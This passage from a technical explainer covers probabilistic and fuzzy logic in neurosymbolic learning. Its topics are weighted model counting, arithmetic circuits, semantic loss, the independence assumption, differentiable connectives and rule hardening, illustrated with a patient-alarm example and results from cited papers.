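So far, a soft truth value has mattered only for which side of a threshold it falls on. It can also be read as a probability. A soft atom of 0.7 then means a 70 per cent chance that the atom is true, and the network's output is the probability that the whole rule is true. Under this reading, the numbers must combine according to the laws of probability. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events. The probability of both is their product, 0.14, but keeping the network's output between 0 and 1 doesn't ensure that it equals this product.

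### Weighted model counting

A world assigns true or false to every atom, so three atoms give eight worlds. If each atom is true with its own probability p, independently of the others, a world's probability is the product of p for every atom that is true in it and 1 − p for every atom that is false. The probability of a rule is the sum of the probabilities of its models, which are the worlds where the rule holds. This sum is called the rule's weighted model count.

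Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen (2025), in *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits*, use the formula "(not A, or C) and (B, or C)", where A has probability 0.99, B 0.5 and C 0.65. It holds in five worlds:

| A | B | C | Probability of this world |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.32175 |
| true | false | true | 0.32175 |
| false | true | true | 0.00325 |
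| false | false | true | 0.00325 |
| false | true | false | 0.00175 |

The count is 0.65175. Each extra atom doubles the number of worlds, so thirty atoms give more than a billion, too many to list in practice.

### From a formula to an arithmetic circuit

An arithmetic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that computes the same sum without listing every world. A compiler can build one by fixing the atoms one at a time. Write a, b and c for the three probabilities. If A is true, the first half of the formula requires C, which also satisfies the second half, so this branch contributes a·c. If A is false, the first half already holds and "B or C" remains. That is true whenever B is, and otherwise only if C is. The circuit is therefore

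a·c + (1 − a)·(b + (1 − b)·c)

which gives 0.6435 + 0.00825 = 0.65175. Plain addition works here because the branches exclude each other, so the sum counts no world twice. Multiplication works because the parts it joins share no atoms. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, point out that the compiled circuit has both properties, while the formula they start from can't be evaluated this way.

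One pass up the circuit computes the count, and one pass down computes its slope with respect to every atom. Each pass takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The slope for A is the rule's probability if A is certainly true minus its probability if A is certainly false, which is c − (b + (1 − b)·c) = 0.65 − 0.825 = −0.175. The slopes for B and C are 0.0035 and 0.995, so all three atoms receive a training signal. A Gödel network would return 0.65 for this formula and pass a signal only to C.

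### Equivalent formulas get equal outputs

The product connectives give 0.6535 × 0.825 = 0.539 for the formula as written, but 0.652 for the logically equivalent "C, or (B and not A)". The weighted model count is 0.652 for both, because it depends only on which worlds satisfy a rule, and equivalent rules are true in the same worlds. For the same reason, the weighted model count of "A or not A" is a + (1 − a) = 1. For patient B, a product network scored the merged oxygen protocol at 0.637, but the protocol's weighted model count is 0.401, which is just the probability of low oxygen.

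Exact counting doesn't change the scores for the original alarm. The rule mentions each atom once, so the parts joined by AND or OR never share an atom, and the product connectives already compute the exact probability. Patient A scores 0.457 and patient B 0.623, so both still fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the Boolean rule's answer.

### Is 0.657 an error?

If three independent atoms each have probability 0.3, the chance that all three are false is 0.7³ = 0.343, so their OR has probability 0.657 and counts as true at a threshold of 0.5. Applying the threshold to each atom first makes all three false, so their OR is false.

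Rounding independent atoms selects the single most probable world, which here is the one where all three are false. The Boolean rule is false in that world. It is true in the other seven worlds, which are each less likely but have a total probability of 0.657. A designer has to decide whether the verdict should describe the most probable world or the rule's more probable truth value.

When a sigmoid is applied to an exactly measured number, the rounded answer is the right one. Patient B's thermometer shows 37.9, which is certainly below 38. The atom's value of 0.378 comes from a steepness that the designer chose to make training possible, and doubling that steepness would change the value to 0.269 for the same reading. Because the value depends on a training setting, it isn't the probability of anything about the patient, and an output of 0.623 that sounds the alarm is a mistake.

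The answer reverses if the atoms are calibrated predictions, meaning, for example, that 30 per cent of the cases given a probability of 0.3 turn out to be true. Suppose three networks estimate a patient's chances of having three unrelated infections, and each returns 0.3. Among 1,000 such patients, about 657 have at least one infection. Reading 0.657 as true is therefore wrong for about 343 patients, while first rounding each atom to false is wrong for about 657.

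Measurement noise can turn one case into the other. Suppose the thermometer's errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the normal one, with a standard deviation of about 0.36 degrees, and all true temperatures are equally likely beforehand. Then the probability that the true temperature exceeds 38 is exactly the alarm's sigmoid with a steepness of 5. If the pulse and oxygen errors are also logistic, independent, and have standard deviations of about 9 beats and 1.8 points, patient B's 0.623 is the correct probability that the true values meet the rule. But if the protocol is written about the displayed readings, the answer for patient B is still definitely no alarm.

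When the output is a probability, a threshold of 0.5 minimises the number of wrong verdicts. That is the right goal only if missed alarms and false alarms are equally bad. If a missed alarm is nine times as bad as a false one, the alarm should sound whenever the probability exceeds 0.1.

The earlier test for product networks applies here in a stronger form. The two verdicts must agree if the most probable world has a probability above 0.5, since that world then outweighs all the others together. Repeated atoms count only once, so a rule with ten atoms that appear a hundred times in total needs a steepness times margin above 2.63 instead of 4.97. Random noise also connects the two verdicts. Daniele and van Krieken prove that their Gödel Trick, a training method that perturbs the atoms of a Gödel network, samples the weighted model count.

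### Semantic loss and DeepProbLog

Xu and colleagues turned the count into a loss function for training neural networks. Up to a constant factor, their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network's outputs satisfy a constraint. It is 0 when the constraint is certain to hold, and about 0.43 for the example formula. They add this loss to the usual one during training, so the network can learn from unlabelled data and from rules about which outputs can occur together.

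In one test, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path between two given points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing. The constraint was that the marked edges form a valid path between those points.

| | Without semantic loss | With semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual edges correct | 85.91% | 83.14% |
| Valid path | 6.99% | 69.89% |
| Whole answer correct | 5.62% | 28.51% |

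The loss made the network far more consistent, but about 30 per cent of its answers still broke the rule, because penalising violations during training doesn't prevent them afterwards. Xu and colleagues also tried fuzzy connectives for the constraint "exactly one class is true". One version always evaluated to 1 and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave a usable training signal.

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the count into a programming language. A program contains logical rules, and neural networks supply the probabilities of some of its facts. In the standard demonstration, the program receives two images of handwritten digits, and the training data give only their sum. The probability that the sum is 1 is the probability of reading 0 and 1 plus that of reading 1 and 0. The network learns to recognise digits from the gradients of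 this expression, without individual labels. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe the final prediction in such systems as the most probable answer. When there are only two possible answers, choosing the more probable one is the same as applying a 0.5 threshold.

### The independence assumption

Multiplying the atoms' probabilities assumes that the atoms are independent given the input, and this assumption can affect whether the result is above 0.5. If three events each have probability 0.3 and always occur together, the probability of at least one is 0.3. If no two ever occur together, it is 0.9. The Gödel OR returns the first value, which is the lowest possible, and the Łukasiewicz OR returns the second, which is the highest. The three probabilities alone therefore don't determine whether the OR should be above 0.5. Errors in separate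 instruments may well be independent, but two predictions from the same blurred video probably aren't.

Assuming independence can also distort learning. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) consider a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. With independent probabilities r and g, the chance of satisfying this rule is 1 − r·g, which is 1 only if r or g is 0. A network that fully satisfies the rule must therefore assign at least one lamp a probability of 0, even without evidence about which lamp is off. It can't represent exactly one lamp being on, with equal chances of red and green. They prove that, in general, an independent model satisfies a rule with certainty only if it fixes some atoms at 0 or 1 and those values alone guarantee the rule.

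Faronius and Dos Martires attribute this bias to the training data. They built the traffic light in DeepProbLog, using images of the digits 0 and 1 as lamps. The networks learned to recognise each lamp almost perfectly when the training data included examples that break the rule, but classified both lamps as off for every input when trained only on examples that satisfy it.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), a rejoinder, uses a task in which even complete labels leave the atoms ambiguous. The network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and is trained only on whether they differ. It gave the right answers in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Fidelity can't reveal this fault, because the swap doesn't change the rule's output. A model that reflected the ambiguity would give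 each reading half the probability. A model that treats the digits as independent would have to give each digit a 0.5 probability of being 1, which makes the probability of "the digits differ" only 0.5. A network with a separate output for each pair of digits, trained with a different loss, did learn to divide the probability between the two readings.

The traffic-light experiment therefore shows that negative examples can remove the bias in a task where they identify the atoms, but not that independence is harmless elsewhere. Both groups accept that DeepProbLog can express dependence if the programmer adds more random facts, and Marra and colleagues call independence "a modelling choice". *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) instead models dependencies between the atoms directly.

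### The cost of counting, and bounds from both sides

Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A circuit is quick to evaluate once built, but Marra and colleagues warn that it can be exponentially larger than the formula. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) note in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that an OR of ANDs, such as the alarm, has an efficient approximation with a statistical guarantee, but an AND of ORs in general does not.

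A common shortcut stops the compiler early and keeps the satisfying worlds found so far, which gives a lower bound on the count. Dierckx and colleagues show that the slope of this bound can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the compiler stops before it examines the worlds of the example formula in which A and B are both false. The probabilities of the worlds it has accepted add up to a·c + (1 − a)·b = 0.6485, only 0.003 below the true count. But the slope of this expression for A is 0.15, while the true slope is −0.175, so training would move A in the wrong direction.

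Their method, LUBAC, also keeps the worlds found to violate the formula. Subtracting the total probability of these worlds from 1 gives an upper bound, here 1 − a·(1 − c) = 0.6535, with a slope of −0.35. The average of the two bounds' slopes is −0.1, which has the right sign. Dierckx and colleagues prove a limit on how far this average can be from the true slope, but the limit doesn't always guarantee the sign. In this example, it only places the true slope between −0.35 and 0.15. Both bounds are above 0.5, however, so the formula is known to pass the 0.5 threshold before the count is finished.

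They tested LUBAC on learning the parameters of three Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain quantities influence one another. The table gives the mean absolute error in predicted probabilities on test queries, after up to 150 seconds of partial compilation per query.

| Circuits used in training | Munin | Pigs | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.127 | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Lower bound only | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.0083 |
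| Upper bound only | 0.078 | 0.012 | 0.0049 |
| Both (LUBAC) | 0.072 | 0.003 | 0.0047 |
| Exact | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.0473 |

LUBAC did best on two networks, but on Munin the lower bound alone had about a third of LUBAC's error. The exact circuits did worst on all three, partly because they had less training data, since training used only the queries that compiled fully within ten minutes. More compilation didn't always help. On Water, LUBAC's error was 0.0007 after only five seconds per query.

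*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) avoids building a complete circuit by fixing the uncertain values one at a time and leaving a branch as soon as the remaining values can't change the answer. An approximate version can stop at any moment with guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability, so a user who needs only a yes-or-no answer could stop once both bounds are on the same side of 0.5. On sums of two-digit numbers, exact DPNL and DeepProbLog both reached 91 per cent accuracy, but DeepProbLog ran out of time on three-digit numbers. On four-digit numbers, exact DPNL reached 83 per cent accuracy with 6.1 seconds of reasoning per example, and the approximate version was within one percentage point of that accuracy in 0.27 seconds.

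At eight digits, only the approximate version finished. It averaged 72 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26 points across runs. A-NeSI trains a neural network to predict the count and gives no guaranteed bounds. It reached 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and its reasoning was more than 50 times as fast.

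## Training without losing the rule

A designer trains a compiled network because part of the rule, or of the system that supplies its inputs, is unknown. The more parts training can adjust, the further the network can move from its original rule.

| Training can adjust | What the network can newly learn | How the rule can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only a perception network below the rule | To supply what the rule needs, such as a pulse from video | The formula stays fixed, but its atoms change meaning |
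| The cut-offs | Better thresholds | The thresholds leave the protocol, even if no verdict was wrong |
| The choice among candidate subformulas | Which conditions matter | A condition disappears because the training data never needed it |
| The connection weights | New combinations of conditions | A neuron stops computing AND or OR |
| Everything | Any pattern in the data | No part of the network has to correspond to a part of the rule |

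If the rule is frozen and the connectives are faithful, the verdict always matches the rule applied to the perception network's outputs, but those outputs can still be wrong. If most alarms in the training data involve fever, a video network can reduce its loss by outputting a fast pulse for every flushed face. The verdict then still follows the formula exactly, but the value for "pulse above 100" depends on flushing rather than on the pulse.

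Training can move an adjustable cut-off even when the network already classifies every example correctly. Suppose two patients have a very fast pulse and normal oxygen, so that only temperature matters. One has a temperature of 38.1 and is labelled "alarm", and the other has 37.7 and is labelled "no alarm". A cut-off of 38 classifies both correctly. But cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, still falls as the outputs get closer to 0 and 1, and it is lowest when the cut-off is midway between the two temperatures, at 37.9. Training therefore lowers the cut-off from 38 to 37.9, and a patient at 37.95 now sets off the alarm.

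Unfaithful connectives add a second source of drift, because training can correct the connective's error by changing the rule. The product network scores patient A at 0.457, although the rule calls for an alarm. Lowering the temperature cut-off below 37.94 raises the score above 0.5 and gives the right verdict, but the original cut-off was right for this patient, and the error came from the multiplication.

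Training can change the logic when the network learns weights or chooses among subformulas. If every patient in the training data with low oxygen also has both a fever and a fast pulse, nothing in the data favors keeping the oxygen branch, so training may remove it. KBANN's penalty on changed weights discourages this, and an LNN's constraints prevent it until the slack variables grow large.

### How much gradient reaches each atom

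The connectives determine which atoms training can change. For an AND of ten atoms with equal values, the slopes of the output are:

| Value of each atom | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 for one atom, 0 for the rest | 0.630 for each | 1 for each |
| 0.8 | 1 for one atom, 0 for the rest | 0.134 for each | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 for one atom, 0 for the rest | 0.010 for each | 0 |

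When AND is computed as a product, the gradient for each atom is the product of all the other atoms' values. If n atoms all have value v, each receives a gradient of v^(n−1), which is about 0.00003 for 100 atoms at 0.9. The Łukasiewicz AND passes on the full gradient if its inputs add up to more than n − 1, and none otherwise. If ten atoms start at values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that they receive any gradient is 1 in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million.

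A logarithm keeps the product from shrinking the slopes in one common case. If the whole formula is an AND that should be true, the loss −ln(output) turns the product into a sum, so an atom at 0.6 gets a slope of −1.67 however many other atoms there are. The logarithm helps less when the AND is inside an OR. If the other branch of the OR already has a value of 0.3, the slope for each of ten atoms at 0.6 shrinks to −0.023.

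For patient A, the Gödel network passes a slope of 1 to the temperature atom and nothing to the others. The product network passes 0.657 to temperature, 0.593 to pulse and 0.571 to oxygen. Training the product network on this patient would therefore also raise the oxygen cut-off slightly, although the patient's oxygen is normal.

The sigmoid then multiplies each slope by its own. The size of the slope of the temperature atom with respect to its cut-off is:

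| Distance from the cut-off | Steepness 5 | Steepness 20 | Steepness 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.35 | 0.0009 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 degree | 0.033 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²⁰ |

At a given distance m, the sigmoid's slope is largest when its steepness is about 1.54/m. A product network with three atoms rounds correctly if steepness times margin is at least 1.35, so the steepness that gives the largest slope at the margin also guarantees correct rounding. With four atoms the minimum rises to 1.67, so larger rules need a steepness above the one that gives the largest slope.

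### Gradient ascent as a local search

Training a Gödel network changes one atom at a time, and Daniele and van Krieken prove that this makes it a form of discrete search. They study satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values that make a formula true. Their formulas are ANDs of clauses, where each clause is an OR of atoms or negated atoms. Gradient ascent raises the value of the whole formula on a scale where positive means true and negative means false.

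The minimum selects the clause with the lowest value, and the maximum selects one atom within it, so only that atom has a non-zero gradient. If the formula is false, the atom belongs to a false clause, and each step moves it towards zero until it changes sign. If the formula is true, each step moves the selected atom further from zero, so its truth value stays the same. Classical local search programs for satisfiability also select a false clause and flip one of its atoms, but they do so by counting true and false clauses, whereas the Gödel network compares numerical values.

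Such a search can get stuck. For example, the formula "(A or B) and not B" is true only when A is true and B is false. Suppose A starts at −0.5 and B at −0.2, with steps of 0.3. "A or B" has the value −0.2, which comes from B, so the first step raises B to 0.1. Now "not B" has the lower value, −0.1, so the next step lowers B back to −0.2. B alternates between these two values forever, and A never changes.

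The Gödel Trick adds random noise to every atom before each evaluation. Suppose A's stored value is −0.5 and B's is −0.2, and the noise is 0.1 for A and −0.4 for B. The noisy values are then −0.4 and −0.6, so "A or B" takes its value from A, and the training step raises A's stored value to −0.2. A second step like this raises it to 0.1, which makes the formula true. The noise doesn't reduce fidelity, because the rounding theorem applies to each noisy evaluation and the designer can switch the noise off after training.

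Daniele and van Krieken tested the method on SATLIB, a public collection of satisfiability problems. They ran each method 100 times per problem. The table shows the average percentage of problems that at least one run solved.

| Problem set | Product | Gödel | Gödel Trick, logistic noise | Gödel Trick, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (UF) | 6.6 | 11.5 | 57.5 | 99.4 |
| Graph colouring (FLAT) | 0 | 1.2 | 20.3 | 80.2 |
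| Planning | 0 | 0 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| Quasigroups (QG) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Hardware checking (BMC) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the random problems, a single run succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time with plain Gödel connectives, 2.9 per cent with the product and 74.5 per cent with uniform noise. Uniform noise probably does better than logistic noise because logistic noise is more often close to zero, so the search explores less. Łukasiewicz connectives failed on all 1,000 problems in the easiest set and were not tested further. Those problems have only 20 atoms, so a computer could try all of the roughly one million assignments. The results show noise helps gradient ascent escape cycles, but Daniele and van Krieken accept that the method lacks the deductive abilities of modern solvers.

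The second test was visual Sudoku, in which a network takes a completed 9-by-9 grid of handwritten digits and classifies it as valid or invalid. Only whole grids are labeled in training, so the network has to learn to read the digits from the "valid" and "invalid" labels.

| Method | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Image network without rules | 51.2% | not reported |
| NeuPSL | 51.5% | not reported |
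| A-NeSI | 62.3% | 20.3 minutes |
| Gödel connectives | 61.2% | 20.5 minutes |
| Gödel Trick | 63.0% | 8.5 minutes |

The last three accuracies are statistically equivalent. The Gödel Trick was faster because it used an operation that takes little compute to ensure that each cell holds exactly one digit. The rules consist of 7,290 clauses, each forbidding two cells from sharing a digit. The gradient of the full formula reaches only one clause at a time, so Daniele and van Krieken first trained on the clauses separately and combined them later.

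This experiment also shows how much accuracy and fidelity can differ. The Sudoku rules are fixed, Gödel connectives apply them faithfully to the digits the network reads, and the mistakes come from misread digits. Recognising a valid grid requires all 81 digits to be right, so a network that reads 99.4 per cent of digits correctly gets a whole grid right only about 61 per cent of the time.

### Smooth versions of the minimum

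A smooth minimum spreads the gradient over several atoms while staying close to the true minimum. The most common version, called log-sum-exp, is

−(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·x₁) + … + e^(−k·xₙ))

where a larger k brings it closer to the minimum. Its slopes always add up to 1. Ten equal atoms get 0.1 each. With k = 20, one atom at 0.6 and nine at 0.9, the lowest atom gets 0.978 and each of the others gets 0.002.

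Log-sum-exp lies below the minimum by up to ln(n)/k, and the gap is largest when all inputs are equal. Ten atoms at 0.6 with k = 20 give 0.6 − 0.115 = 0.485, which rounds to false although every atom is true. To prevent this, k must exceed ln(n)/d, where d is how far the lowest true atom is above 0.5. Here, k must be above 23.

Dividing the sum inside the logarithm by n removes the gap for equal inputs, but a false AND can then round to true. For example, one false atom at 0.45 and nine at 1 give 0.565. A designer can choose between this risk and the undivided version's risk of missing a true AND.

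Any smooth function that avoids this problem has a drawback. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) studies robots that learn tasks written in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes what must happen over time. Its scale also runs from negative (false) to positive (true). The paper proves that an AND can't be smooth everywhere, give the correct sign and be idempotent (return x when all its inputs are x) at the same time.

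The proof uses the slopes at the point where both inputs, x and y, are zero. If y is positive, the output must change sign when x does, so by continuity the AND of 0 and y is 0 for every positive y. The slope in y at (0, 0) is therefore zero, and so is the slope in x. But if the AND of x and x is x, raising both inputs together must raise the output at the same rate, which is impossible for a smooth function with two zero slopes.

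On the scale from 0 to 1, this point is (0.5, 0.5). A designer who wants correct verdicts must accept either a kink or zero slopes there. If the slopes are zero, training gets no signal from a patient who is exactly on both cut-offs.

### Annealing and hard forward passes

Steepness annealing starts training with gentle sigmoids and gradually makes them steeper. Early on, a patient one degree from the cut-off still influences it. Later, only patients near the cut-off do, but by then the atoms are close enough to 0 or 1 for unfaithful connectives to round correctly. The same approach works for k in a smooth minimum, and neural DNF networks use it for their biases.

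The schedule has to end at a steepness that meets the bound for the whole formula, or the final network can still give wrong verdicts. The schedule can also preserve early errors. While the sigmoids are gentle, training may lower the temperature cut-off to 37.94 to make up for the product's low scores. Steeper sigmoids make that change unnecessary, but by then most patients contribute too little gradient to move the cut-off back.

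Another method, usually called the straight-through estimator, computes the output with hard comparisons and Boolean connectives, and the gradient with the slopes of the soft version. The network applies its current rule exactly at every step of training, so later rounding can't change its outputs.

Suppose a clinician decides that patient B should have set off the alarm, so the label is 1 but the hard output is 0. With a squared-error loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and slopes from the product network, one training step lowers the temperature cut-off by 0.138, to 37.86. Patient B's temperature of 37.9 degrees now counts as a fever, and the alarm sounds. Patient A has no effect on the cut-offs because the Boolean rule already classifies A correctly, which makes the error zero.

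The method uses the gradient of a different function from the one being evaluated, so a step can increase the real error, and the usual guarantees for gradient descent don't apply. As with the soft version, the gradient is close to zero when a misclassified patient is far from every cut-off and the sigmoids are steep.

### Shadow-lifting

When AND is computed as the minimum, improving one condition changes the result only if that condition was the lowest. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. An AND has the shadow-lifting property if all its partial derivatives are positive whenever its inputs share the same non-zero value, so that raising any one input raises the output. The product has this property, unlike the minimum.

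Varnai and Dimarogonas claim that an AND with this property can't be associative, meaning that the grouping of its inputs must matter. They compare the inputs {1, 1, 1 + ε} with {1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε} for a small positive ε. If grouping didn't matter, the equal inputs in each set could merge first. Both sets would then reduce to {1, 1 + ε} and get the same score, although the second should score higher.

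Merging equal inputs requires idempotence, which the remark omits. This condition is essential because the product is both associative and shadow-lifting. The correct claim is that no AND can be shadow-lifting, idempotent and associative at once. The example doesn't prove even that, because the definition covers slopes only where all inputs are equal and doesn't directly determine which of the two sets should score higher.

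A short proof supplies the missing argument for any continuous AND whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. For a fixed number x, let h(w) be the AND of x and w. Associativity and idempotence give h(h(w)) = h(w), so h leaves every value it takes unchanged. Shadow-lifting makes h increase as w passes x, and since h is continuous, it takes every value close to x. The AND of x and w is therefore w whenever w is close enough to x.

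By the same reasoning, the AND of w and x is x whenever x is close enough to w, though the required distance may differ from point to point. An interval contains uncountably many points, so some single distance must work for infinitely many of them. Two of those points lie closer together than that distance, so their AND would have to equal both of them, which is impossible.

Published accounts differ on whether the claim had been proved. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) write that the original proof fails in their framework, and they leave the question open. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers treat the result as proved. The argument above supports the claim for every connective in their comparison, since all of them are continuous.

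Shadow-lifting is compatible with the 0.5 threshold, however. The ordinal sum described earlier uses a rescaled product when both inputs are above 0.5. A designer can also use one when both are below 0.5, by setting the AND to 2xy. The result is associative, always rounds correctly and is shadow-lifting everywhere except at 0.5. It isn't idempotent, and its gradient shrinks faster than the ordinary product's. With ten atoms at 0.9, the slope for each atom is 0.134, compared with 0.387 for the ordinary product.

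Varnai and Dimarogonas give up associativity instead. When all inputs are positive, their AND is a weighted average that gives the lowest input the most weight. A different formula keeps the output negative when any input is negative. A parameter ν sets how close the result is to the minimum. For every ν, the output has the same sign as the minimum, so the rounding argument extends to whole formulas, again excluding zero. A designer can therefore also anneal ν without making the verdict wrong. With ν = 3, patient A scores 0.543 on the signed scale and patient B scores −0.432, and both verdicts are right.

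However, the output of this AND sometimes falls when an input rises. If one input is −1 and the other rises from −0.5 to 1, making the second condition true, the output falls from −0.928 to −0.998. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that any AND with all the properties they want must have some behaviour of this kind.

In tests on a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two regions, with 25 runs per setting, the new AND satisfied the task 20 to 25 per cent faster than the minimum did. But when the robot had no guidance towards the regions, 84 per cent of runs with the minimum found a feasible solution, compared with 60 per cent for the new AND. The learning method tried random variations instead of following gradients, so these results may not carry over to gradient descent.

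### Comparing the logics on paper

Ślusarz and colleagues compare six logics within one formal language. One of them, DL2, uses values from minus infinity to 0, where only 0 is true. Its AND adds the values, and its OR multiplies them and makes the result negative, much like GradSAT's losses with the sign reversed. The first four columns of the table are findings from Ślusarz and colleagues, and the last column follows from the definitions of the connectives.

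| Logic | Shadow-lifting | Idempotent | Associative | Sound | Connectives keep the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | no | yes | yes | yes | yes, except at 0.5 |
| Product | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Yager | no | no | yes | no | no |
| DL2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes, but it has no general NOT |
| STL | yes | yes | no | no | yes, except at 0 |

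"Sound" here means that a formula with the highest possible value is true, whereas fidelity concerns every value. The product is sound because it reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1, but a 0.5 threshold rounds 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to false even though it rounds both inputs to true. Ślusarz and colleagues don't count STL as sound because its highest value is infinity, which no ordinary comparison reaches, although its connectives preserve the sign.

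Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) revised this entry in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* after checking the logics with Coq, a program that verifies proofs. They proved that STL is sound for formulas without NOT. Equality needs care in this logic because "a equals b" has the value −|a − b|, so a true equality has the value 0, which the sign argument has to exclude.

The table's "yes" for STL in the shadow-lifting column also depends on the definition. Ślusarz and colleagues require positive slopes at all non-zero inputs, not only where the inputs are equal. STL fails this stricter test, as the fall from −0.928 to −0.998 shows.

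Affeldt and colleagues (2026) prove that STL's AND tends to the minimum as ν grows. In the limit, the operator becomes associative but loses shadow-lifting, as the impossibility result implies.

### What the experiments measured

The best logic differs between experiments. Medina Grespan and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and two others to predict the last digit of the sum and of the product of two digits. Only the digit classifier had labels, and the other two learned from rules linking them to it. "Coherence" is the share of test pairs on which the predictions obeyed those rules. The table shows results with 1,000 labelled digits, along with scores on a second task, dividing sentences into phrases.

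| Relaxation | Digit accuracy | Coherence | Phrase score (F1), all data and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 95.0% | 86.4% | 85.5 |
| Product, "if A then C" as "not A, or C" | 95.1% | 79.0% | 89.2 |
| Product, "if A then C" as a ratio | 96.3% | 89.1% | 89.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | 95.8% | 77.4% | 87.6 |

The best-performing implication gives "if A then C" the value 1 when a ≤ c and c/a otherwise. It isn't faithful at 0.5. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.46, A is true and C is false, so the implication should be false, but its value is 0.511.

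The comparison is also less even than it looks. Gödel training was unstable from a random start, so Medina Grespan and colleagues first trained those networks with the product. The Łukasiewicz AND gave almost no gradient at the start, so they replaced it with a plain sum of the atoms. The row labelled Łukasiewicz therefore reports results for a different function.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen experimented with adding rules to a standard loss. The largest improvements came from unusual combinations of connectives that no longer obey the usual laws of logic.

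Gödel connectives did much better in *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, where Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained a network to recognise German traffic signs. The training constraint required the total probability of each group of related signs, such as speed limits, to be either very high or very low. For each logic, they searched for inputs that broke the constraint and automatically adjusted the constraint's weight in the loss.

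| Logic | Correct predictions | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 22.2% |
| DL2 | 31.9% | 84.1% |
| Gödel | 34.8% | 99.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 34.1% | 74.5% |
| Reichenbach (based on the product) | 28.0% | 79.8% |
| Yager | 33.4% | 90.1% |

Gödel logic scored highest on the constraint, even though it lacks shadow-lifting, and had the most correct predictions of any logic. But every logic lowered the network's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A network can also satisfy the constraint perfectly without recognising any signs, by labelling every image a speed limit. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on the task, and suggest asking which properties each kind of constraint needs instead of looking for one best logic.

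Neither Medina Grespan and colleagues nor Flinkow and colleagues measured fidelity. Coherence and constraint satisfaction are closer to it than accuracy is, but they measure only whether a network's predictions obey a rule. A network could satisfy its constraint on every test image even if the soft formula used to train it rounds to the wrong answer on many of them.

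## Turning a trained network back into a hard rule

If training has changed only the cut-offs, hardening means copying the new cut-offs into the original Boolean formula. Hardening is more difficult when training has also selected which conditions belong in the rule. The network stores that selection as soft weights, for example 0.7 for keeping "low oxygen", but a Boolean rule either contains a condition or doesn't. Hardening must round each weight to 0 or 1, and the resulting rule may give different outputs from the network.

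One reason rounding can change the rule is that many small weights can matter together. Take a neuron that computes the product OR of ten conditions, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1. When all ten conditions are true, the output is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.651, which is above 0.5 and so counts as true. Rounding sets every weight to 0 and leaves an OR with no conditions, which is always false.

An AND can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose a weight w turns a condition x into 1 − w(1 − x), and the AND multiplies the results. Two false conditions with weights of 0.4 then give 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is false at the 0.5 threshold. Rounding the weights to 0 drops both conditions, so the hardened rule gives true. The conditions in these examples are exactly 0 or 1, so steeper comparisons wouldn't help.

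Changed verdicts can lower accuracy or, where the network was wrong, raise it.

### Choosing between subformulas

Bizzaro and Daniele designed Logic of Hypotheses (LoH) so that rounding the weights changes no verdicts. It extends ordinary logic with a choice operator, which takes a list of formulas and learns to select one. For example, a designer who is unsure what should accompany a fever can write

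fever AND choose(fast pulse, low oxygen)

This expression stands for two possible rules, and training has to find the better one. The options can be long formulas. If "true" is an option in an AND, or "false" is an option in an OR, training can drop a condition. The alarm rule could become "(fever AND fast pulse) OR choose(low oxygen, false)", which keeps the first branch fixed and lets training determine whether the low-oxygen condition stays.

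To make the choice differentiable, LoH gives each option Fᵢ a weight wᵢ and replaces the operator with an OR of the terms "wᵢ AND Fᵢ". With Gödel connectives, this becomes

max(min(w₁, F₁), …, min(wₙ, Fₙ))

Each weight caps its option, so an option with a weight below 0.5 can't make the result true.

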